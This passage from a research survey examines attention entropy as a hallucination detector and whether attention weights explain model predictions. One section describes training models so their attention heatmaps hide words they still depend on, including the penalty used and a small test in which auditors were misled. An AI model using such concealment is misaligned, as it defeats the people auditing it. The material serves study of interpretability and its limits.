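| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval-QA, with evidence passage | 0.941 (first) | 0.902 (first) | 0.866 (first) |
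| TruthfulQA | 0.603 (last) | 0.581 (last) | 0.489 (middle) |
| FEVER | 0.686 (middle) | 0.580 (middle) | 0.609 (last) |
| Simple facts, such as capitals | 0.639 (last) | 0.774 (middle) | 0.683 (last) |

Choosing the best layer after seeing the results slightly inflates the scores. With 400 items, the best of three unrelated scores with no predictive value would average about 0.52. This inflation is much too small to explain the difference between HaluEval-QA and the other datasets.

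HaluEval-QA was the only dataset whose prompts included a passage with evidence. Aiersilan's explanation is that attention concentrates on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer and spreads out when it does not.

The first layer cannot detect this kind of support. Each of its input vectors represents only a token and its position, so the last answer token's attention does not depend on the meaning of the whole answer. It could still depend on matching words. If the true answer is "Paris" and the passage contains "Paris", a head that attends to identical words would concentrate on it. If the false answer ends with a full stop or a word missing from the passage, the same head may have nothing to match. This could help catch unsupported answers, but it would fail if a false answer also came from the passage.

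Answer length is another possible explanation, since *The Illusion of Progress* found that false answers in HaluEval also tend to be longer, and Aiersilan does not adjust entropy for length. But the direct effect of length is probably too small to explain an AUROC of 0.94. If the passage and question have 120 tokens, the true answer has 3 and the false one has 15, the maximum entropy is 4.81 nats for the true answer and 4.91 for the false one. Lengthening the prompt from 80 to 160 tokens would change the maximum by almost 0.7 nats, which would hide most of that difference.

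The closest available figures support this. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.610 for length alone on the dialogue part of HaluEval and 0.546 on TruthfulQA. Neither figure covers the question-answering part of HaluEval, which Aiersilan used.

Wording is a more serious problem than length. *PARALLAX* (2026) tested a detector that uses only the text of an answer. It reached 0.98 on HaluEval but did no better than chance on answers that models generated during the test. True and false answers in HaluEval therefore differ enough in wording that a method can separate them without any information about the model's knowledge. The text-only detector did worst on TruthfulQA, where Aiersilan's attention entropy was also close to chance.

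Either the evidence passage or the wording could therefore explain why attention entropy works on HaluEval-QA. Repeating the measurement with the same answers without the passage would help separate the two explanations. If the AUROC stayed near 0.94, the passage could not be the reason.

The other two studies give no sign that evidence in the prompt makes attention spread more informative. For HeadEntropy and all three of van Dijk's models, the AUROC was lower on HotpotQA, which supplies passages, than on TriviaQA, which does not. The two datasets' questions also differ in difficulty, so this comparison is only suggestive.

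Even on HaluEval-QA, a simple probe on the internal vectors of one middle layer outperformed attention entropy, scoring at least 0.997 there and at least 0.904 on the other datasets. The probe could also use differences in wording, so its scores are no better than the entropy results as evidence about what the model knows.

### Studies that disagree about the same models

In *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026) had four models answer questions from TruthfulQA and NQ-Open, a collection of real Google searches, and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B had more diffuse attention in wrong answers. In Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, attention entropy did not differ noticeably between correct and wrong answers.

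Ostmeier and colleagues found that HeadEntropy nearly failed on Llama-3.1-8B but reached 0.800 on Qwen3-32B. Jalilifard and colleagues found the reverse, with a clear difference in Llama and almost none in Qwen. The two studies used different questions and formulas, so the link between attention spread and correctness seems to depend on the details of the test as much as on the model.

The formula used by Jalilifard and colleagues makes length a likely contributor. They treat the whole attention matrix of a head as one distribution over pairs of tokens and calculate its joint entropy:

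$$H(U,V) = H(U) + H(V \mid U)$$

Here $U$ is the token that attends and $V$ the token it attends to. The second term is the average entropy of the individual attention distributions. The first term describes how the total weight is divided among the attending tokens. Each token has roughly the same total, so this term is close to $\ln n$ for a text of $n$ tokens. Doubling the length therefore adds about 0.69 nats to the joint entropy, even if every token's attention stays as concentrated as before. Jalilifard and colleagues call their features independent of response length, but this is true only of the number of features, not their values.

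In Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, tokens in most heads instead gave more weight to themselves when the answer was wrong. More weight on a single position usually means sharper attention. Jalilifard and colleagues see both patterns as failures to share context between tokens, since a token can collect too little from each of many others or rely too much on itself.

Entropy contributed little to their final detector, whose main features measure how much weight tokens give to other tokens rather than themselves. Adding entropy raised the AUROC by 0.004 to 0.017, to final values between 0.735 and 0.853. Phi-4 had one of the largest gains, although its average entropy barely differed between correct and wrong answers. A probe can use small differences between heads that cancel out in the average.

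Comparisons between whole models give only weak evidence that more diffuse attention goes with more wrong answers. *$S^3$* (2026) tested versions of one Qwen model on 4,326 short factual questions. Three of them gave wrong answers to 78.7%, 80.4% and 81.3% of the questions they answered, in order of increasing attention entropy. These differences are small, and the versions did not all answer the same questions, since the most diffuse one left 675 unanswered and the original model left 116.

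### Attention entropy and next-token entropy

Li and colleagues found a weak negative correlation between attention entropy and next-token entropy, which counts against reading diffuse attention as uncertainty about the next word. A model may be uncertain how to continue a calculation that depends on just two earlier numbers, and it may predict a linking phrase confidently after drawing on the whole argument.

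Selecting training tokens by next-token entropy also worked better than selecting them by attention entropy. When Li and colleagues trained a reasoning model on only the 20% of tokens with the highest next-token entropy, it averaged 34.35 on four mathematics and science benchmarks. Training on the 20% with the highest attention entropy gave an average of 22.10, and five of eight runs collapsed. The gap suggests that the two measures do not identify the same uncertain tokens.

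Whether HeadEntropy or next-token entropy detects errors better depends on the model. Next-token entropy did better on Llama, with an AUROC of 0.723 against 0.536, while HeadEntropy did much better on Qwen3-8B, with 0.821 against 0.628. Calling both "the model's uncertainty" hides this difference. The two may catch different errors, so combining them might work better than using either alone.

### Where attention goes

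Some detectors track which tokens receive the attention weight rather than how sharply it is concentrated. Lookback Lens, which Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares the attention on the prompt with the attention on the model's own earlier output. It distinguishes a head that puts 0.9 of its weight on one word of the prompt from a head that puts 0.9 on one word of the model's answer, even though the two can have the same entropy.

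In Ostmeier and colleagues' comparison, an untrained average of this ratio beat HeadEntropy on TriviaQA and FEVER. On MATH it scored 0.376, so correct solutions usually had less attention on the prompt. This makes sense because later steps in a mathematical solution build on earlier ones. Where a model should attend depends on the task, so a fixed rule about the location of attention can fail, as can one about its sharpness.

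*Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) presents RAUQ, a method that detects hallucinations using attention heads that normally attend to the preceding token. In one example, such a head gave the preceding token much less weight when the model produced the wrong word "falcon". Across ten good and ten bad answers, only the attention on the two preceding tokens differed clearly. The weight lost by the preceding token can spread out or move to another single token, so entropy may rise or stay the same.

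Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features*, look for the false words within an answer. They measure how much attention each token receives, how evenly that attention is spread over the tokens it comes from, and how widely the token spreads its own attention. They treat a strong focus on a suspicious word as a possible warning, because false words may attend mainly to each other, in which case low entropy is a sign of error.

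Other methods treat attention as a network, with tokens as points and attention weights as connections. LapEigvals describes this network by the eigenvalues of its Laplacian, a matrix that subtracts the attention weights from each token's total. Tokens cannot attend to later ones, so the matrix is triangular and its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries. Each entry is a token's total minus the weight the token gives itself, so the method depends on self-attention weights as well as on the wider network. TOHA measures how differently the prompt and the response are connected.

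Van Dijk compares the KL-based probe with several of these detectors. On HotpotQA with Mistral-7B, the probe scored 0.78, TOHA 0.71 and LLM-Check 0.48. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.2-3B, the probe scored 0.835 and LapEigvals 0.836. The figures for the other methods come from earlier papers, so differences in prompts or grading could account for small gaps. Ostmeier and colleagues measured an average of 0.685 for LLM-Check's attention score, compared with Van Dijk's 0.48 for LLM-Check, so a detector's rank in one comparison is weak evidence of its rank in another.

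### What each study controls for

| Possible confound | Ostmeier and colleagues | van Dijk | Aiersilan | Jalilifard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer wording | Model's own answers | Model's own answers | Supplied answers, no control | Model's own answers |
| Answer length | No control | Tested alone, one model and dataset | No control | No control |
| Question difficulty | No control | Prompt-only test | True and false answers to the same question | No control |
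| Evidence in the prompt | Datasets with and without | Datasets with and without | Only HaluEval-QA has it | No dataset has it |
| Attention sinks | Included | Included | Included | Included, noted as a limitation |
| Choice of head or layer | All heads, fixed direction | Probe chooses heads and signs | Best of three layers | Probe chooses signs |

No study separates the weight on attention sinks from the rest of the attention weight, so a detector could be responding to the number of idle heads. An idle head that puts 0.95 of its weight on the sink has a trace of about 0.10, which HeadEntropy treats as concentrated attention. A head that splits its weight equally between the sink and one relevant word contributes more, but its trace of 0.50 makes it look less concentrated.

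Answer length is the easiest confound to address. *The First Token Knows* (2026) controls for it in testing a confidence score based on a model's output probabilities. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the score's correlation with answer length ranged from −0.13 to −0.16 across three models. Adjusting for whether each answer was correct reduced the correlation to between −0.02 and −0.04, so length itself had little connection with the score. On TriviaQA, a correlation of up to −0.18 remained after this adjustment. Ostmeier and colleagues, van Dijk, and Jalilifard and colleagues have already collected the answers and scores needed to do the same calculation for attention entropy.

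## What happens when attention weights or inputs are changed

Sharp attention may tend to accompany correct answers only because easy questions produce both. To find out whether a heavily weighted word determined an output, researchers have to change the weight or the word and run the model again. In these experiments, large changes to the weights often have little effect on the output, even when the original attention was concentrated on a few words. Researchers have argued since 2019 about what this implies.

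*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of work on the internal mechanisms of language models, describes how such tests work. Researchers run the model normally, then set one internal quantity to a new value and hold everything else constant. A large change in the output means the quantity mattered.

Deleting a word from the input tests the importance of the word itself, because deletion also changes the vectors of neighbouring words and all the other attention weights. Changing the word's attention weight after the encoder has finished changes only how the vectors are mixed, so it tests the attention layer instead.

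### Comparing attention with other measures of importance

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied models in which a recurrent encoder reads a text, one attention layer averages the encoder's vectors, and a final layer makes a prediction. Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the predictions.

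They compared attention with two other measures: the size of each word's gradient and leave-one-out, the change in the output when they deleted the word. The table gives Kendall's tau. Without ties, a tau of 0.40 means two rankings put 70% of word pairs in the same order.

| Task | Gradient, recurrent encoder | Leave-one-out, recurrent encoder | Gradient, no mixing between words |
|---|---|---|---|
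| Positive film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Hockey posts (20 Newsgroups) | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| Business news (AG News) | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Patients with diabetes | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Agreement was much higher in the last column, where the encoder processed each word separately. Jain and Wallace suspect that recurrent encoders lower agreement because they mix information between words.

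Long texts contain many irrelevant words, and their arbitrary ranking could lower tau. But this noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which was generally much higher than the agreement of either with attention.

### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace kept the encoder's vectors fixed and shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times. In one negative film review, the model put a large weight on "waste" and gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights changed this probability by a median of only 0.006.

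Jain and Wallace plotted the median change in output for each text against its largest original weight. Only the texts with concentrated attention are informative, because shuffling nearly equal weights hardly changes the mixture. If one word in a 179-word review has a weight of 0.9, shuffling almost always moves that weight to another word. Even so, the output hardly changed for many texts with a large maximum weight. Texts the model classified as describing a patient with diabetes were an exception. They suggest that a few words, when present, are strong evidence of diabetes, so moving attention away from those words changes the prediction.

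The arithmetic of these classifiers explains how a weight of 0.9 can have so little effect. Let $u_t$ be the class score that the final layer would give to the vector at position $t$ alone. Leaving out a constant, the predicted probability is

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t u_t\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the average score into the range from 0 to 1. Removing word $j$ and rescaling the other weights changes the average by

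$$\alpha_j\,(\bar{u}_{-j} - u_j)$$

where $\bar{u}_{-j}$ is the weighted average score of the remaining words. The effect therefore depends on the weight and on how much the word's score differs from the rest. The invented example below uses weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 in both rows.

| What each vector contains | Class scores | Output | Output without the first word |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentiment of the whole text | 3.0, 2.9, 3.1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
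| Only its own word | 5, −1, 0 | 0.98 | 0.38 |

The two heatmaps would look identical, but only the second identifies a word that the prediction depends on.

Jain and Wallace also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones but change the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference between weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for identical distributions and 0.69 for distributions that share no words. For many texts, they found weights whose divergence from the original ones was close to this maximum. In the film review, they could move the attention from "waste" to "was" without changing the prediction.

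If concentrated attention were a more reliable explanation, such alternatives should be harder to find when the largest weight is high. Jain and Wallace found only a weak trend in this direction, with many exceptions in every dataset.

Adversarial weights are easier to find when the model's prediction is confident. Any average class score above 4.6 gives a probability above 0.99, so the weights can change a great deal while the output stays within 0.01 of the original. The adversarial weights show that different heatmaps can lead to the same prediction from the same encoder vectors, but not that the words highlighted in the original heatmap were irrelevant.

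### Removing items until the decision changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) held attention to a lower standard, asking only whether the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of which words those vectors represent. Their models classified questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten possible classes.

"Is Attention Interpretable?" (Serrano and Smith, 2019) first compares the effect on the model's output of removing the item with the largest attention weight and of removing a random item. Removing the top item usually had the larger effect. When it did not, the two items usually had similar weights. But even when the weights differed by 0.4, the difference in effect was often close to zero. The difference in effect rose clearly only when the weights were further apart, which happens when one item has a very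 high weight. In this test, very sharp attention was therefore more informative than moderately sharp attention.

However, removing the top item left the predicted class unchanged in the vast majority of texts. This surprised Serrano and Smith because many of their models attended to ten or fewer sentences. One reason may be redundancy. For example, several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to identify its topic.

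One experiment tested sets of items by removing vectors in order of attention weight until the predicted class changed. It repeated this with a random order, an order based on the gradient for each weight, and an order based on the weight multiplied by its gradient. A better ranking should change the decision after fewer removals. The attention order often needed fewer removals than the random order, but in many texts it needed more than the gradient order. In every model with an encoder, the number of texts in which the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order was at least 1.6 times the number in which it needed more.

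Redundancy alone cannot explain this gap, because the same redundancy affected both rankings. But the gradient has an advantage because it distinguishes items that support the predicted class from items that count against it. An attention ranking may put opposing evidence first, and removing that evidence makes the original decision less likely to change.

The encoder again made a large difference. With recurrent encoders, the models' decisions often did not change until most of the text had been removed. They changed sooner when the encoder combined only neighbouring words, and much sooner when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, attention ranked items about as well as the gradient did, or better.

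### Words that count against the prediction

Liu and colleagues found that removing a model's most heavily weighted input often makes the model more confident, which they count as a violation. Other common tests of faithfulness did not detect the problem. For example, the sufficiency test, which checks whether the highest-ranked inputs are enough to preserve the prediction, gave similar results whether or not the top input had the wrong sign. Liu and colleagues suggest that such tests hide an error at the top of the ranking because they average over so many inputs.

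A violation can mean either that a word opposes the prediction or that it supports the prediction less than the other words do. Suppose a word has a class score of 1 and a weight of 0.5, and the remaining words have an average score of 3. The word supports the prediction, but removing it and rescaling the weights raises the average from 2 to 3 and the model's confidence from 0.88 to 0.95. Liu and colleagues averaged the results of three ways of removing an input, which reduces the influence of any one method but does not distinguish between these two cases.

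### The case for attention as an explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the weak correlations that Jain and Wallace found but reject the argument from adversarial weights, mainly because no model produced those weights. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the layers that calculate them and chose new ones separately for each text. In a two-class model, the search has 179 weights to adjust for an average film review, and the output is a single number, so it is bound to find many solutions. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that people may offer attention as *an* explanation without claiming it is the only one.

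Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether these tasks needed attention by training the same models with the weights fixed at equal values and comparing the F-scores. On the two news datasets, equal weights lowered the F-score by less than 0.01. If a model gains nothing from learning its weights, shuffling them provides little evidence about attention in models that do, so Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded both datasets.

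Training the same model from different random starting points provided another baseline. For patients without diabetes, attention weights varied so much between these ordinary models that the large differences Jain and Wallace found look less remarkable.

They then trained complete adversarial models. Each one learned to match the original model's predictions $\hat{y}_b$ while moving its attention $\alpha_a$ away from the original attention $\alpha_b$:

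$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \parallel \alpha_b)$$

TVD is the difference between the predictions, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and a larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on changing the attention. The table gives F-scores. The last row uses the most divergent attention reported, with a JSD between 0.65 and 0.69.

| Model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews (SST) | Film reviews (IMDB) |
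|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Adversary, JSD of 0.41 to 0.51 | 0.775 | 0.942 | 0.823 | 0.906 |
| Adversary, most divergent | 0.643 | 0.872 | 0.811 | 0.885 |

Complete models with quite different attention can therefore perform as well as the original, so part of Jain and Wallace's claim holds under the stricter test. Attention seems easiest to change without hurting performance on tasks where the model needs it least. On film reviews, an adversary whose attention barely overlapped with the original still did slightly better than a model with equal weights. But on the medical tasks, where learned attention helped most, the most divergent adversaries did worse than the equal-we 
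ight model.

The final test used the attention weights to guide a simpler network that processes each word without its context. If the weights identify useful words, the simpler network should perform better with them.

| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
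| From the original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four tasks, the simpler network performed better with the original model's weights than with weights it learned itself, which is good evidence that trained attention is not arbitrary. The adversary's weights were far less useful on every task except anaemia, where they were closer to the original weights.

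This test measures whether the weights point to informative words, not whether they explain the model that produced them. An adversary might put its weight on "was" because its encoder has moved information about "waste" to that position. The weight would then be useless to a network that receives only the word "was", even though the adversary uses the information at that position.

Tutek and Šnajder also object that the trained adversaries learn to copy the original model's predictions, including its mistakes. The adversaries may therefore learn similar attention patterns, which would make alternatives seem rarer than they are. A high JSD is also ambiguous, since the new weights may highlight other relevant words or irrelevant ones. Tutek and Šnajder trace the whole problem to training. Text classification does not train a recurrent encoder to preserve each word's identity, so the vector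 at a position can lose its connection to the word there.

### Changing attention during translation

These classifiers may be a poor guide to models that generate text. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) trained and tested models with equal attention weights. Performance fell by an average of 0.1% on tasks with one input text, but by 49.5% on tasks with a pair of texts and 51.2% on generation tasks.

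Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) tested whether a recurrent German-to-English model still chose the same word when they changed its attention at one step, leaving the rest of the translation as it was (*Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*). In one sentence, the model produced "accessible" while attending mostly to "verfügbar", the German word for it. It produced the same word when they removed all attention from "verfügbar" and put the largest weight on "alle" ("everyone").

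They separated function words, such as "the" and "is", from content words, and counted punctuation and the end-of-sentence token as function words.

| Change to the attention weights | Function words kept | Content words kept |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle them, moving the largest weight | 33% | 6% |
| Make them equal | 53% | 11% |
| Remove the largest weight | 52% | 15% |
| Any of these three | 68% | 21% |
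| Put all the weight on the top word | 71% | 83% |
| Remove all attention | 9% | 0% |

The combined figures of 68% and 21% are lower limits, because other weights might preserve more words. Function words made up 68% of the output tokens, so the three changes together preserved about 53% of all tokens.

Source attention matters more for content words. Moradi and colleagues suggest that function words depend more on the translation so far. Some content words were also easy to preserve, such as "course" (87%) and "thank" (83%), which often occur in fixed phrases.

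The 68% figure somewhat overstates how often a contradictory explanation exists, because equal weights do not point to a different source word. Only the shuffled weights reliably single out another position at random, and with them the model still produced the same word for 33% of function words and 6% of content words. The test also records only whether the same word remained the most probable, so its probability may have fallen considerably.

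The row that puts all the weight on the top word helps interpret sharp attention. That word's vector alone preserved 83% of content words, but the other 17% changed without the smaller weights. A heatmap that shows only the strongest link would omit information needed to produce those words.

For the end-of-sentence token, at least one of the three changes preserved the output in 94% of cases. Moradi and colleagues therefore advise against using attention to investigate why a translation stops too early.

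### Training a model to hide what it uses

An ordinary model has no reason to produce misleading attention, but a developer might. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to put little weight on chosen words while still using them. They added a penalty to the training objective:

$$R = -\lambda \log(1 - \alpha^\top m)$$

The vector $m$ has a 1 for each chosen word and a 0 for every other word, so $\alpha^\top m$ is the total attention weight on the chosen words. The penalty is 0 when this total is 0 and grows without limit as the total approaches 1.

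The table gives accuracy, with the share of attention on the chosen words in brackets. For BERT, this share comes from whichever head gives those words the most weight.

| Task and chosen words | Without those words | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician, recurrent (gender words) | 93.3% | 96.4% (50.3%) | 96.7% (under 0.01%) |
| Gender of a person, recurrent (gender words) | 63.3% | 100% (96.8%) | 100% (under 0.000001%) |
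| Sentiment, recurrent (the whole review) | 49.1% | 76.9% (77.7%) | 61.0% (0.07%) |
| Sentiment, BERT (the whole review) | 50.4% | 90.8% (96.2%) | 90.2% (under 0.001%) |

In the sentiment task, the input combined a film review with an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia. BERT still classified over 90% of the reviews correctly while almost all the attention that Pruthi and colleagues measured was on the Wikipedia sentence. Hiding the source of a decision can reduce accuracy, though, and the recurrent model lost much of its accuracy.

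When the remaining attention on gender words was set to zero, the recurrent model still identified the person's gender in over 99% of cases because its encoder had already copied the information to other positions. The accuracy of a simpler model without an encoder fell to about 50%. That model had learned longer vectors for the gender words, so even a tiny attention weight on them contributed useful information.

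The penalty also worked in English-to-German translation, though it reduced performance more. It cut the attention on aligned words from 20.6% to 7.0%, while BLEU fell from 24.4 to 23.7. Cutting that attention to 1.1% reduced BLEU to 20.6, still above the 18.5 of a model with equal attention weights.

Pruthi and colleagues then showed three graduate students the heatmaps of three occupation classifiers with similar accuracy. Each student judged 50 predictions from each classifier, then rated from 1 to 4 how well the highlighted words captured the reasons for the predictions.

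| Attention shown | Predictions judged to depend on gender | Average trust rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 3.00 |
| Trained to avoid gender words | 0% | 2.67 |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary | 0% | 1.00 |

The adversary usually put all its attention on one uninformative word, which made its heatmaps very sharp but unconvincing. The model trained to keep attention off gender words still highlighted relevant words such as "medicine", and the students trusted it almost as much as the unmanipulated model. Three participants are too few to estimate how often people would be fooled, but the result shows how a developer could mislead an auditor.

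Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to detached weights does not apply here, because these are complete models that produce their own attention. However, they were deliberately trained to mislead. They show that a model can use a word even when its attention to that word is low, but they do not show that this usually happens under ordinary training.

### Interventions in large language models

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how results like those of 2019 encouraged researchers to intervene on attention heads instead of relying on heatmaps. These interventions are harder to interpret in large language models than in small classifiers, because attention is no longer a single step just before the output. Later layers can compensate for a change or get the same information through another path.

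A common method blocks attention between chosen positions. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) does this by adding $-\infty$ to the scores before the softmax, which gives the blocked positions a weight of zero and rescales the others. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) used the method on a model that answers questions about images. Blocking attention from the answer position to the question reduced accuracy from 0.588 to 0.532 when the question came after the image, but had no effect when the question came first.

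The model may still have relied heavily on the question despite these results, because tokens between the question and the answer could attend to the question and pass its content on. Blocking one connection measures only what the direct route adds to these indirect ones, so a small effect cannot show that the model ignored the blocked text.

Blocking attention to different parts of the prompt can also show which part supports the answer, which the entropy of the attention weights cannot. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) blocks attention to the instructions, the worked examples or the test problem, five layers at a time, and reports the percentage change in the answer's average log probability. These percentages are hard to compare between models because the same fall in log probability makes a more confident model seem more sensitive. For example,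 a fall of 0.1 is a 100% change from −0.1 but a 10% change from −1.

Other experiments disable whole heads. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies models that repeat a false number of objects from the prompt. It replaces a head's output at every position with the average over all positions, then counts how often the model switches to the true number. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a classifier to distinguish right from wrong outputs by their attention patterns, then compares the effect of disabling the heads most useful to the classifier with that of disabling random heads. This could show whether heads that predict correctness also help to produce it, which the detectors based on attention spread do not test. But disabling a head removes both its weights and the information it carries,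 so these experiments cannot show whether the weights alone are a good explanation.

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to the 2019 experiments. Dangal and Shakya changed the attention weights directly by raising the scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head of four language models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. The average weight on these tokens rose by 16% to 24%, but performance did not reliably improve in GPT-2 or the smaller of two LLaMA models. In OPT-1.3B, gains over short distances roughly cancelled losses over longer ones. The larger LLaMA model performed worse, although that result comes from only two runs.

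This is weaker evidence than it seems. The intervention raised attention by adding 2 to the scores, which should multiply a token's weight relative to unchanged tokens by 7.4. If function tokens had 40% of a head's weight, they should then have 83%. The actual rise was much smaller, which suggests that the intervention was weaker than intended or that the measurement missed part of it. Dangal and Shakya also checked the weights only for tokens five positions away, although they tested performance at distances of up to 90.

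They also found that the rate at which average attention falls with distance does not predict how well a model retrieves facts. Their figures for a distance of 80 tokens suggest otherwise:

| Model | Fall in attention since distance 5 | Target ranked above all distractors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 10.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.7% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 84.0% |

The models that kept more of their attention retrieved more facts. Because the comparison covers just three models of different designs and sizes, it is no evidence that attention caused the difference, but it does not count against a link either.

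Dangal and Shakya found a clearer effect when they changed the input. In GPT-2, inserting commas between neighbouring content words lowered the probability of a word 80 tokens away by 0.007, while inserting random content words lowered it by 0.029. They conclude that function tokens matter because of the information in their vectors, not because of the attention they receive. However, they inserted the commas at chosen positions and the content words at random ones, so position may explain part of the difference.

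*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) also changed the input, by inserting five kinds of text into a model's context. Only one kind affected how often the model abandoned its task, and it was not the kind that received the most attention. The attention measurements cover 36 matched cases and only the last full-attention layer, so the effective text may have received more attention in an earlier layer.

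## What happens when models are trained to attend more sharply

Softmax gives every position some weight, so even a sharp heatmap has a tail of small weights that may affect the output. Models can be trained to shrink or remove this tail, usually with little loss of accuracy. In text classifiers, however, this training has not reliably made predictions depend on fewer words, because the encoder can still mix information from different words before attention is applied. Restricting attention in every layer of a language model gives clearer results, but the retrained model may work differently from the original.

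### Ways to sharpen attention

The simplest method adds the entropy of the attention weights to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda H(\alpha)$$

A larger $\lambda$ puts more pressure on the model to concentrate its attention. The weights still come from a softmax, so none reaches exactly zero.

Sparsemax replaces the softmax. It treats the scores $z$ as a point in space and finds the nearest valid set of attention weights:

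$$\text{sparsemax}(z) = \underset{p}{\arg\min}\ \lVert p - z \rVert^2 \quad \text{with } p_i \geq 0,\ \sum_i p_i = 1$$

The solution is $p_i = \max(z_i - \tau, 0)$, where the threshold $\tau$ makes the weights sum to one. For scores of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.5, so the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. If the top score is at least 1 higher than every other score, it gets all the weight.

Two related functions, entmax and sparsegen, control how sparse the weights are. Entmax is a family that includes both softmax and sparsemax, with 1.5-entmax between them. Sparsegen subtracts $\lambda \lVert p \rVert^2$ from the distance that sparsemax minimises. In its simplest form, sparsegen is the same as dividing the scores by $1-\lambda$ and then applying sparsemax, so a $\lambda$ closer to 1 gives sharper attention.

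| Function | Score 1.2 | Score 0.8 | Score 0.1 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 1.01 |
| 1.5-entmax | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| Sparsemax | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Sparsegen, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.33 |

Hard attention goes further and passes on the vector from a single position. During training, the model picks this position at random, using the attention weights as probabilities. This choice has no gradient, so hard attention is more difficult to train.

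### Sparse attention over mixed vectors

Meister and colleagues tested whether sparse attention identifies a small set of influential words. They trained classifiers on film reviews (IMDb), short reviews (SST) and newsgroup posts (20 Newsgroups). Each classifier used either a two-layer Transformer or an LSTM, a type of recurrent network.

Because encoders mix words, Meister and colleagues measured the influence of each input word $x_i$ on the length of each internal vector $h_p$:

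$$g_{h_p}(x_i) = \frac{\big\lVert \partial \lVert h_p \rVert / \partial x_i \big\rVert}{\sum_k \big\lVert \partial \lVert h_p \rVert / \partial x_k \big\rVert}$$

These shares sum to one. The table gives their normalised entropy, which is 0 if a vector depends on a single word.

| Model | IMDb | 20 Newsgroups | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, softmax | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| LSTM, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
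| Transformer, softmax | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

Sparsemax lowered the entropy in five of the six comparisons, but only by 0.02 to 0.10. In a 200-word review, an entropy of 0.72 corresponds to equal influence from about 45 words. Even if sparse attention selects one vector, that vector can depend on much of the text.

Sparsemax did seem to improve the ranking of the internal vectors. In the LSTM, the correlation (Kendall's tau) between their attention weights and their gradients rose from between 0.77 and 0.80 to between 0.97 and 0.98. But much of this follows from the arithmetic. A vector whose score is below the threshold has a weight of zero and also a gradient of zero, so the two rankings agree about it automatically. If 5 of 100 vectors have nonzero weights, tau is at least 0.96, whatever the order of those five. (The version of tau that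 Meister and colleagues used leaves out pairs that are tied in both rankings.)

There was no comparable improvement for the input words. The correlation between attention and the words' gradients fell in four of the six comparisons, most in the IMDb Transformer, where it dropped from 0.67 to 0.44. It rose in the other two, including the SST LSTM, where it went from 0.25 to 0.45.

### Does sharper attention spread influence more widely?

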